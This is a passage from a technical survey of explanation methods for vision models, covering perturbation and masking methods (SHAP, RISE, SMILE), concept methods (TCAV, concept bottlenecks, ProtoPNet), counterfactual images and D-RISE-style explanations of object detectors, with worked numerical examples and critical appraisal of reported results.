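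Lundberg and Lee define *F*(*S*) as the average score over everything the hidden parts might contain, given the visible parts. Because this average is hard to compute, they suggest assuming that the hidden parts are independent of the visible ones. This assumption is false for photographs, since half of a dog's face is strong evidence about the other half.

Shapley values matched the equal-weight linear fit above, but they do not in general. If the score were 0.9 with all three patches visible and 0.1 otherwise, each patch's Shapley value would be 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27, while the linear fit would give each patch 0.2. Lundberg and Lee say that LIME's own weights don't produce Shapley values either, and they derived weights that do. Their method, Kernel SHAP, forces the formula to be exact for the empty and the complete picture. A mask that leaves *k* of *d* patches visible otherwise gets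 the weight

(*d* − 1) / [(number of ways to choose *k* patches from *d*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

With ten patches, a mask that hides only one patch or leaves only one visible gets 70 times the weight of a mask that leaves five visible. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to any image with nearly all its patches hidden.

Exact Shapley values take too many model calls when there are more than a handful of patches, so software estimates them by sampling random patch orders or, with Kernel SHAP, random masks.

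### RISE

Superpixels may not follow the regions that matter to a classifier. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, therefore used random masks that take no account of what the picture shows. They draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, switch each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the picture and shift it by a random amount. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks, counting each mask by how visible it leaves that pixel:

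*a*ᵢ = [1 / (*N* × *p*)] × Σₖ *F*(*x* under mask *k*) × *M*ₖ(*i*)

*N* is the number of masks, *p* is the average visibility of a pixel, and *M*ₖ(*i*) is the visibility of pixel *i* under mask *k*, from 0 to 1.

In the three-patch example, the average score is 0.80 with A visible, 0.75 with B visible and 0.575 with C visible. C's average is above zero even though C never affects the score, because A and B are often visible when C is. Only the ranking of these values is meaningful. Subtracting 0.575, the average score over all eight masks, would leave 0.225, 0.175 and 0, which are half the Shapley values.

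The ranking is often informative. ResNet50, a convolutional network, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues also compared methods by removing the most important pixels first and averaging the classifier's score as pixels were removed. A lower average is better. On ResNet50, the average was 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion. The comparison with LIME was uneven because RISE used 8,000 masked images and LIME used 1,000.

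The RISE paper also applied its method to a captioning model. The target score was the probability of the next word, given the image and the words so far. The paper shows separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". As with Grad-CAM's captions, a person had to choose each word before its map could be made.

### Optimised masks

Instead of averaging over random masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single informative one. Their mask *m* gives each pixel a value between 1 (unchanged) and 0 (fully replaced by a constant colour, noise or a blur). In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to destroy the score while hiding as little as possible:

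minimise λ × (amount hidden) + *F*(*x* under mask *m*)

The preservation game instead looks for the smallest visible part that keeps the score high:

minimise λ × (amount visible) − *F*(*x* under mask *m*)

λ sets the price of each hidden or visible patch. Take λ = 0.3 in the three-patch example, and allow only whole patches. Hiding A and B costs 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, less than any other choice in the deletion game. In the preservation game, keeping A alone gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is also the lowest. So the first game selects the head and the body, and the second selects only the head. Neither result divides the 0.8 among the patches.

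The search follows the gradient of this total for about 300 steps, so it requires white-box access, even though Fong and Vedaldi describe the method as model-agnostic. In one picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. They blurred each by hand and confirmed that blurring the spoon lowered the score more. In some ImageNet pictures with this label that they looked through, spoons seemed to be more common than jars.

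Their masks also led, on average, to the smallest boxes that suppressed the score by a given amount, though this test closely resembles what the method optimises. In the pointing game, on about 20,000 COCO images, the masks hit the object 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for Grad-CAM and 44.5 per cent for simple occlusion. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected their method to do well on this test, because a minimal mask may cover an informative detail outside the object.

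The result depends on λ and other weights that have to be set by hand. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes this balancing problem by fixing the visible area and searching for the mask of that size with the highest score. In the example, the best mask leaves A visible if one patch is allowed, and A and B if two are allowed.

### Unnatural pictures

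All these methods rely on a classifier's scores for masked images, which differ from the ordinary photographs it was trained on. When a grey rectangle covers part of an image, the score may drop because of the rectangle itself rather than because of what it hides.

Optimised masks are affected most because the search can exploit such reactions. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's early attempts, the mask drew sharp patterns in the sky instead of hiding a pole as intended, which lowered the score just as effectively. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. They reduced the problem by making masks smooth and coarse, and by shifting the picture slightly at random during the search so that the mask couldn't depend on exact pixel positions. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) still lists such artefacts among the method's drawbacks.

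Random masks can add false evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval piece of a picture on a plain background "balloon". They use coarse, smooth masks partly because hiding pixels independently can change the classifier's score sharply for no meaningful reason.

Filling the masked area with a blur adds fewer false edges than filling it with a flat colour, but it may hide too little. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, good classifiers can usually recover the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. Some researchers use random pixels, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes. The fill can also be accidental. Many classifiers first subtract an average colour from the picture. Multiplying by a mask before this step fills the masked area with black, while multiplying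 afterwards fills it with the average colour. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that using RISE on a preprocessed picture sets the fill implicitly.

The heatmap also depends on how the software divides the image into patches. If it merged A and B into one patch, that patch would get the whole 0.8, and nobody could tell that the head mattered more than the body. By default, LIME divides the image with a segmentation algorithm called Quick-Shift. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) tried several alternatives on a classifier for malaria images and found that the explanations differed.

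A dishonest developer can also exploit unnatural inputs by building a model that detects them and uses a forbidden feature, such as race, only on real inputs.

### Variation between runs and the number of model calls

A 7 by 7 grid allows 2^49 masks, and 8,000 samples cover about one in 70 billion of them. A small sample can give misleading scores, even in the three-patch example. Suppose RISE draws only four masks: one shows A and C, one shows all three patches, one shows only B, and one shows nothing. RISE then gives A 0.80, B 0.75 and C 0.80. The lawn appears as important as the head because the same masks happened to show both.

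More samples reduce this error. Over three runs on ResNet50, the standard deviation of RISE's average score in the removal test was only 0.0005. But that average covers a whole dataset, and Petsiuk and colleagues show individual maps with noisy backgrounds, especially for pictures with objects of different sizes.

The remedy is expensive because every masked picture needs its own run of the classifier:

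| Method | Typical number of runs for one heatmap |
|---|---|
| Occlusion (64-pixel square, 8-pixel steps, 224-pixel picture) | 441 |
| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Optimised masks | About 300, each with a backward pass |
| Exact Shapley values for 50 regions | More than a thousand trillion |

A plain gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass, but in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took about ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction. Hardware is much faster now, but the number of model runs has not fallen much. In 2026, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* used 4,000 masks per image for RISE.

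### SMILE and other attempts at stability and speed

Several variants of LIME are designed to give more consistent explanations. BayLIME replaces the linear fit with a Bayesian one that can include prior knowledge, and S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs. Dehghani notes that BayLIME depends on its prior assumptions and that S-LIME takes more computation.

SMILE, from Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, changes how LIME measures distance. For images, LIME compares the lists of which regions are on and off, using cosine distance. Two masked pictures with the same number of hidden regions therefore get the same weight, even if one has lost the dog's head and the other a strip of sky. SMILE compares the pictures themselves, as distributions of values. Its usual measure is the Wasserstein distance:

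*W* = ∫ |*P*₁(*v*) − *P*₂(*v*)| d*v*

*P*₁(*v*) and *P*₂(*v*) are the shares of values at or below *v* in the original and the masked picture, so *W* is the area between the two cumulative curves. In a picture of four pixels with brightness 0, 0.4, 1 and 1, hiding one of the white pixels with a mid-grey fill of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, while hiding the 0.4 pixel gives 0.025. SMILE then computes the weight as exp(−*W*² / σ²) and fits the linear formula as LIME does.

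For tables of data, SMILE also draws more samples around each altered input and averages the model's predictions over them. This smooths sudden jumps in the output but multiplies the number of model calls. For images, the new distance changes only how much each masked image counts in the fit, so it cannot correct a score distorted by an unnatural image.

The evidence for SMILE on images is thin, because Aslansefat and colleagues measured it on only one photograph, of a dog. SMILE had a higher coverage score than LIME for how well the explanation matched the dog's outline (0.583 against 0.508), but LIME scored slightly higher once they accounted for the size of the attributions (0.0289 against 0.0282). Both scores measure agreement with the outline, not faithfulness. Analysing the picture took about a minute with LIME and four to five minutes with SMILE.

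Their other tests did not use images. LIME and S-LIME gave somewhat unstable explanations over 20 repetitions on a known formula with five variables, while SMILE, BayLIME and SHAP were stable. They also tested a model built to mislead explanation methods into attributing its predictions to an irrelevant feature. That feature received 99.6 per cent of LIME's total attribution, 32.1 per cent of SMILE's and 24.9 per cent of SHAP's. SHAP therefore did best on this test, although the paper lists beating both LIME and SHAP among SMILE's capabilities. The conclusion that SMILE has "modest but useful advantages" over methods such as LIME is closer to the results. Later work has extended SMILE to new kinds of input, including geographical areas in *Geo-SMILE* (2026) and the prompts of generative models in Dehghani's thesis.

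Researchers have mostly tried to speed up masking by finding better masks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends coarser versions of RISE for microscope slides, which are far larger than ordinary photographs. It also describes Transformer Input Sampling, which adapts RISE to vision transformers by sampling tokens instead of pixels. Leaving tokens out should avoid the need for a fill colour, but it requires access to the model's internals. MFPP replaces RISE's grid with image segments at several scales. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) adapts MFPP to detectors and finds it a promising alternative to D-RISE when only a small number of masks can be used.

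## Explanations by concepts, prototypes and changed images

A heatmap shows which part of an image contributed to a score, but not which features of that part mattered. If it highlights a zebra's flank, the classifier may have responded to the stripes, the colours or the horse-like outline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that no kind of pixel attribution relates a prediction to an abstract concept.

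People can also misread heatmaps badly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. In some training sets the word always matched the picture, and in others it was often or always random. They then tested each network on pictures without words to measure how much it relied on the image. Fifty people used heatmaps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to rate how much the image and the word had mattered to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

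### Testing for a concept with TCAV

Kim and colleagues propose testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra":

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty examples of a concept were enough in one of their tests.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations of one layer. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector *v*.
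3. For each zebra picture, compute the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to that layer's activations, and multiply it by *v*: *S(x)* = ∇*F* · *v*. A positive result means that a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the score.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S(x)* is positive.
5. Repeat this with many different random sets (typically 500), and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

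If the layer has only two neurons, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the picture counts as positive, as it would if *S* were 0.001. A TCAV score of 0.9 therefore means that moving the layer's activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class score for 90 per cent of the pictures, not that the concept supplies 90 per cent of the evidence.

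The significance test is necessary because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test ruled it out.

In the experiment with written words, the TCAV scores closely followed what each network had used. On ordinary classifiers, TCAV linked stripes to zebras and red to fire engines, but it also linked "female" to aprons. None of these concepts was among the classifiers' labels. TCAV also helped explain why a model that graded diabetic eye disease often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. The model's score for "mild" was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease.

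The main objection to TCAV is that the analyst chooses the concepts. It cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test, and the example pictures may contain more than the analyst intended. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because of the suits. They partly address this problem by comparing rival concepts directly, for example by training the boundary between stripes and dots instead of between stripes and random pictures. They leave discovering concepts automatically to future work, which later researchers have attempted with methods such as sparse autoencoders.

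### Matching units to labelled regions

Network Dissection works in the opposite direction. It starts from the network's own units (the filters that each produce one feature map) and searches a large list of concepts for the one that fits each unit best. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and compared these with the labelled regions for 1,197 concepts:

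overlap score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

Suppose a unit's regions cover 100,000 pixels over the whole collection, lamps cover 150,000, and 50,000 pixels belong to both. The score is 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples shown reach an overlap of only 0.3, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Bau and colleagues had already reported that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to judge the labels. For the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per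 cent of the labels written by people.

A further experiment suggests that individual units do represent concepts. When Bau and colleagues replaced that layer's 256 units with random mixtures of them, which carry exactly the same information, the number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent.

Network Dissection describes what activates a "lamp" unit but doesn't show whether the unit affects the classifier's output, which is the more serious objection in "Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts". It has this limitation because it uses no target score, but the lack of one also makes it easy to apply to other models. Bau and colleagues used it on networks that had learned, without class labels, to colour black-and-white pictures or solve visual puzzles.

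### Concept bottleneck models

A network may never have learned the concepts that its users care about. A concept bottleneck model has to learn them, because it computes the label from its predicted concept values alone:

label = *f*(*g*(*x*))

A concept bottleneck model uses one function, *g*, to turn the image into concept values and another, *f*, to turn those values into a label. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used such models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the best versions had a slightly smaller typical error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3). On the birds, the best version misclassified 19.9 per cent of pictures, against 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

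They also tried to recover the bird attributes from the ordinary network's activations with linear classifiers, as TCAV does. The classifiers were wrong about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for the bottleneck model. TCAV may therefore be testing an imprecise version of the concept.

A user can also change a concept value and see whether the label changes, which directly tests a statement such as "without the narrow joint space, the grade would have been lower". Replacing two predicted concept values with the radiologists' own reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, someone has to label the concepts in the training data, and unlike a post hoc method, this method can't explain a model already in use.

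The best-known objection is leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the concepts were always false and accuracy should have been 50 per cent. It was 69 per cent, because the model passes a probability to its second stage instead of a yes or no. One digit may get 0.02 for "is a four" and another 0.0001, and the second stage can learn which values go with odd digits. A reader of the explanation would conclude that "fourness" matters, when the probability is carrying other information about the digit's shape.

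Rounding each concept's probability to yes or no can reduce leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that this brought accuracy back to about 50 per cent on data where the concepts were designed to be uninformative. But Mahinpei and colleagues had already warned that a moderate number of yes-or-no concepts can still leak information, even if the concepts are meaningless.

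Newer concept bottleneck designs haven't solved the problem of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly harm performance. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests that concept embedding models, which give each concept a richer representation, may be even less interpretable than the original models. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which ran each design once, concept embedding models leaked more information about the label than the original models (0.098 against 0.052). An energy-based design scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts explain the prediction.

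Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", for example, a model can't recognise reptiles reliably unless the missing information gets through some other way. Vision-language models can now suggest and label concepts automatically, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones. This is a good argument about accuracy but a weaker defence of the explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But if the second stage sees only yes-or-no values that carry no extra information, those values do determine the label, even though the model is wrong more often.

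### ProtoPNet and "this looks like that"

ProtoPNet replaces named concepts with example patches, so nobody has to label any parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed it for tasks such as identifying birds. Its convolutional layers turn a picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers. The network also learns ten prototypes per species, which are lists of the same length. It compares every prototype with every cell:

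similarity = log[(*D*² + 1) / (*D*² + ε)]

*D* is the distance between the two lists, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The software keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype and scores each species with a weighted sum of these values. During training, it replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training picture of the same species, so that people can look at it.

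In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, and the best match for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The first match adds more to the total for "clay-coloured sparrow" than the second adds to the total for "Brewer's sparrow".

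The classifier makes its decision by adding up these similarities, so the explanation describes the actual computation, whereas LIME's is a separate approximation. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of an ordinary network. But the network measures similarity in its latent space, where two patches can be close for reasons people don't see. Someone who sees two sparrow heads side by side will probably assume that their shape matters, when the match may depend on colour or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this problem with a method for explaining the prototypes. That is a reasonable remedy, but it means that a model built to be self-explanatory needs a second explanation.

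### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a slightly changed picture that gets a different output. A simple way to find one is to search for a new picture *x*′ that

minimises (distance between *x* and *x*′) − λ × *F*(*x*′)

where *F* is the score of the desired new label and λ sets how much a higher score is worth. The trouble is that a classifier's score can change a great deal without any visible change in the picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the gradients have an average size of 0.01, shifting every number by only 0.01 in the right direction raises the score by about 15, as long as the score stays roughly linear. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues made one from a picture that did not show a zebra, with changes too small to see, and the network classified it as a zebra with 99 per cent confidence.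 This tells a user nothing about what zebras look like to the classifier.

A generative model can prevent this. The search changes a latent code *z* instead of the pixels themselves, and the generator *G* turns the code into a picture *G(z)*. Because the generator has learned to produce plausible pictures, it is much harder for the search to add invisible noise, and a higher score usually requires a visible change such as a beard or a different beak. StylEx does this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, CVPR 2025) says that methods of this kind usually need a new generator for every classifier, and that a person has to work out what each change means.

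Their own method, DiffEx, needs no training. A vision-language model first lists attributes for the subject, from general to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". An image editor based on a diffusion model applies each attribute to a set of pictures. The attribute's influence is the change in the classifier's average score:

influence = |average score after editing − average score before|

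Trying every combination would take too long, so DiffEx keeps the most influential general attributes and adds more specific ones only where they increase the influence.

Kazimi and colleagues tested DiffEx on classifiers of faces, animals, plant disease, retina scans, food, clothes and places. A collar made the pet classifier much more likely to predict "dog", probably because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training pictures. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone barely affected an age classifier, but changing both shifted its prediction strongly towards a younger age. The paper lists ten attributes for each of six classifiers, compared with three to eight in StylEx. DiffEx therefore covers more attributes, but the counts don't show whether each one is a faithful explanation.

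The preprint *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) reports a user study in which 35 people looked at edited bird pictures and chose from four answers which attribute explained the edit. They were right 88.4 per cent of the time with DiffEx, 76.5 per cent with StylEx and 53 per cent with Grad-CAM. The study is less convincing than these scores make it look, because only the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the attribute, and the test measured whether people recognised the edit, not whether the classifier depended on it.

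Unintended changes are a bigger problem for faithfulness. In a separate study, 50 people rated how well the edits preserved the rest of the image, and the average was only about 3.2 out of 5. If adding glasses also ages the skin, the explanation attributes the effect of both changes to the glasses. The preprint acknowledges this problem and warns that it matters most for medical images.

Even with perfect edits, there may be several counterfactuals to choose from. Glasses, a beard or grey hair might each be enough to change a prediction from "young" to "old". The same problem arises when someone changes a language model's prompt to see what alters its answer. A natural response is to show several counterfactuals, and DiffEx also ranks them by their average influence. But its ranking covers only attributes that the vision-language model listed and the editor could draw, so, as with TCAV, the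 explanation depends on who or what chooses the concepts.

DiffEx uses generative models as tools to explain a classifier. Foundation models are often used as tools for explanation too. Kazmierczak and colleagues collected 122 studies, published up to January 2025, that combine explanation methods with vision foundation models. In 96 of them, the foundation model helps produce explanations, while only 26 aim to make foundation models themselves easier to explain. These counts include studies of non-generative models such as CLIP, so they don't directly measure the amount of research on explaining generative models.

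## Explaining object detectors

Masking methods for classifiers compare the same class score across all the masked pictures, but a detector's boxes change from one masked picture to the next. Suppose a detector finds two dogs in a photograph, and someone wants to know why it drew a box around the left one. If they hide part of the picture and run the detector again, it may return a slightly shifted box, one large box around both dogs, or a box around only the right one. The highest "dog" probability might stay at 0.95 throughout, because at least one dog is always visible.

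Gradient methods can start from the class probability of one chosen box. But when Petsiuk and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM and YOLOv3, a detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass, the heatmap highlighted every object of a similar category. Explaining the class probability also doesn't explain why the detector placed the box's edges where it did.

### The D-RISE similarity score

D-RISE first converts the detection into a list of numbers: the corners of the box, an objectness of 1, and a class list with 1 for the chosen label and 0 for every other label. It then runs the detector on a randomly masked picture and compares each candidate box with this target:

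similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels moves 11 pixels sideways, the old and new positions share 8,900 pixels and together cover 11,100, so the overlap is about 0.8.

Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two class lists. If the target is "dog" and a candidate has probabilities of 0.60 for "dog" and 0.29 for "cat", the class similarity is about 0.9. Only the ratio between the probabilities matters, so 0.06 and 0.029 would give the same result. The third factor is the candidate's objectness score. D-RISE leaves this factor out for detectors that don't compute one, such as Faster R-CNN.

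D-RISE calculates a candidate's similarity by multiplying its overlap, class similarity and objectness, so one low value is enough to make the result low. Values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give a similarity of 0.36. A box in exactly the right place with a class similarity of 0.1 can't score above 0.1.

Each masked picture produces many candidates, and D-RISE keeps only the highest similarity among them. If a second candidate has an overlap of 0.6, a class similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, its similarity is 0.513, so the masked picture scores 0.513 instead of 0.36. This solves the problem of finding the old box among the new ones. The heatmap is then a weighted sum of the masks, as in RISE:

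heatmap = Σₖ *S*ₖ × *M*ₖ

*S*ₖ is the highest similarity under mask *k*, and *M*ₖ is the mask itself. The same set of masked pictures can explain every detection in the image, because only the comparison with the target changes. Petsiuk and colleagues made most of their heatmaps with 5,000 masks based on a 16-by-16 grid. On an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, this took about 70 seconds per picture with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them.

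### How well D-RISE works

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with plain gradients and Grad-CAM on YOLOv3's detections in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the labelled box for 96.6 per cent of detections with D-RISE, 73.0 per cent with gradients and 52.3 per cent with Grad-CAM.

D-RISE was also compared with gradients on a deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first (lower is better), and an insertion test, which adds them first to an empty picture (higher is better). It scored 0.044 on deletion, barely better than the 0.046 for gradients, and 0.562 on insertion, compared with 0.456 for gradients. Both tests measured the detector's output with the similarity formula that D-RISE uses, which probably favoured it.

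In a user study of D-RISE, 32 people looked at heatmaps for 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and a smaller, much less accurate version of it had detected correctly. They preferred the better detector's heatmap in 50.2 per cent of responses and the worse detector's in 27.4 per cent, so the heatmaps gave some indication of which detector was better. But every heatmap came from D-RISE, so the study doesn't show that D-RISE is more useful than other methods.

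A test with planted markers is more convincing because Petsiuk and colleagues knew what the detector had learned. They put a coloured dot on a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training pictures, then trained YOLOv3 on them. When they later placed the dot well away from a hydrant, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE heatmap highlighted the dot. The average heatmap over all hydrant detections also had a bright spot in the top left corner. They argue that this average heatmap could have alerted a developer who didn't know about the dots.

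### Context and missed objects

A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a heatmap can show which parts of the image it used to find that object. D-RISE showed that detectors also use evidence from outside the box, such as ski poles when detecting skis and the tap when detecting a sink. The people who labelled COCO had not counted the tap as part of the sink, so it usually lay just above the box, and the average heatmap for "sink" was bright there. Inside the box, a cat's face mattered more than its body, and the Apple logo mattered a great deal for "laptop".

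D-RISE can also examine an object that the detector missed, because a user can enter the correct box and label by hand instead of using one of the detector's outputs as the target. In one picture with an undetected backpack, the heatmap still highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that the detector had recognised relevant features and that the failure probably came later, for example when it discarded overlapping candidates. If the heatmap had shown no relevant region, the detector would probably never have learned the necessary features. They add that gradient methods can't do this because they need a detection to start from.

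However, the user has to know where the missed object is, and a doctor who needs help finding a tumour doesn't know this. Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, therefore used a method that doesn't require the location. When a two-stage detector found nothing in an ultrasound picture, they counted how many of the regions proposed by its first stage covered each pixel. In the examples they show, the proposals clustered around the border of the picture. The resulting maps only show where the detector searched. They also looked similar whether the picture contained a missed nodule or no nodule, so a doctor could not use them to tell these cases apart.

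Nguyen and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on pictures in which the detector found something. Only D-RISE produced a separate heatmap for each box. When the detector drew one correct box and one false one, the other methods, including LIME, LRP and Grad-CAM, highlighted both.

### The effect of the target score

The clearest evidence that the target score made the difference comes from Andres and colleagues, who applied RISE and D-RISE to YOLOv8, a later relative of YOLOv3, with the same number and type of masks. The main difference was that the RISE score ignored the box's position. On pictures of a workspace with one person and one robotic gripper, the two methods gave very similar heatmaps. On pictures of a table with many identical batteries, the brightest point fell on the right battery 1.4 per cent of the time with RISE and 100 per cent with D-RISE. The gap is very large,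 although the battery collection had only seven pictures.

The ordinary deletion test has the same flaw as RISE. If a picture shows two people and the test removes one, the highest "person" score stays high because the other is still there. Andres and colleagues therefore propose D-Deletion, which counts only candidates that have the right label and overlap sufficiently with the original box. For the individual batteries, D-RISE scored a poor 0.621 on ordinary deletion but 0.031 on D-Deletion, because removing one battery eliminated that battery's box.

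They also had to change the target score. YOLOv8's standard software outputs only the most probable class for each box, so they dropped class similarity and multiplied overlap by objectness. A masked image can therefore get a full score even if the detector no longer labels the object "battery". Even a black-box method thus depends on how much of the detector's output is available. BODEM, which Andres and colleagues describe briefly, is for the extreme case where only the box coordinates are available. It starts with large masks and then refines the regions that matter. Without labels or probabilities, it can hardly explain why an object got its label.

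### Better masks for the same score

Once D-RISE had provided a target score, other researchers could reuse it with masks from newer classifier methods. (SODEx took another route. It treats the detector as a yes-or-no classifier for one object and passes that to LIME, which marks the most important segments.)

D-CLOSE, from Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, addresses the choice of mask size. A grid that suits a large object is too coarse for a small one, and a user can't know the right size in advance. D-CLOSE therefore divides the picture into segments at five levels of detail, from 150 segments to 2,400, and uses 800 masks at each level. For each level it computes a D-RISE heatmap and divides every pixel's value by the number of times that pixel was visible, so that pixels don't look important merely because the random masks showed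 them more often. It then merges the five heatmaps, starting with the first two:

merged = (*S*₁ + *S*₂) × *S*₂

It repeats this step with each further level. The multiplication removes any region that scores zero at a later level, however bright it was before.

On COCO with the YOLOX detector, D-CLOSE scored 2.7 per cent on deletion and 90.9 per cent on insertion, while D-RISE scored 4.3 and 81.2. D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object and D-RISE took 99, partly because D-CLOSE used 4,000 masks instead of 5,000. For small objects, 28 per cent of the heatmap's brightness lay inside the labelled box with D-CLOSE and less than 0.1 per cent with D-RISE. For large objects, the shares were 84 per cent with D-CLOSE and 56 per cent with D-RISE.

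Truong and colleagues also tested the parts of D-CLOSE separately, and their results show that a more focused heatmap need not be much more faithful to the detector's behaviour. They measured overall faithfulness by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Replacing the grid with segments raised this measure from 76.9 to 87.3. Adding the other two steps, which merge the levels, raised it only to 88.1, although the share of the heatmap's brightness inside the box rose from 12 to 35 per cent.

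D-MFPP, from Andres and colleagues, combines MFPP's segments with the D-RISE score. Its results are mixed even with few masks, which is when they recommend using it. On the workspace pictures, D-MFPP had a better D-Deletion score than D-RISE with 500 masks (0.051 against 0.070), a worse one with 1,000 (0.068 against 0.052), and a slightly worse one with 5,000 (0.047 against 0.044). With only 18 test pictures, these differences may well be due to chance.

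### Gradients for a single box

D-RISE combines label and location in one number, so its heatmap can't show which evidence determined the label and which determined the box's edges. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) explains each number in the detection separately. The target score *F* can be the box's class score or any of its four coordinates, all of which have gradients.

Grad-CAM highlights every dog in the picture because it averages away the position of the gradients. ODAM instead keeps the gradient at each cell of a feature map *A*ᵏ, smooths it slightly over the neighbouring cells, and multiplies it by the activation there:

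ODAM = ReLU(Σₖ smooth(∂*F* / ∂*A*ᵏ) × *A*ᵏ)

Suppose a feature map has only two cells, one on each of two dogs, and both have an activation of 5. The score of the left dog's box has a gradient of 0.4 at the left cell and 0 at the right one. Grad-CAM would average the gradients to 0.2 and give both dogs a value of 1. Without smoothing, ODAM would give the left dog 2 and the right dog 0.

This qualifies the lesson from D-RISE. Gradient methods could explain a detector without a new score for the whole detection, since a box's class score was enough once the method kept track of position. But someone still had to choose a number that belonged to one particular box, and explaining five numbers requires five heatmaps. To get a single picture, Zhao and Chan merge the heatmaps by taking the highest value at each point.

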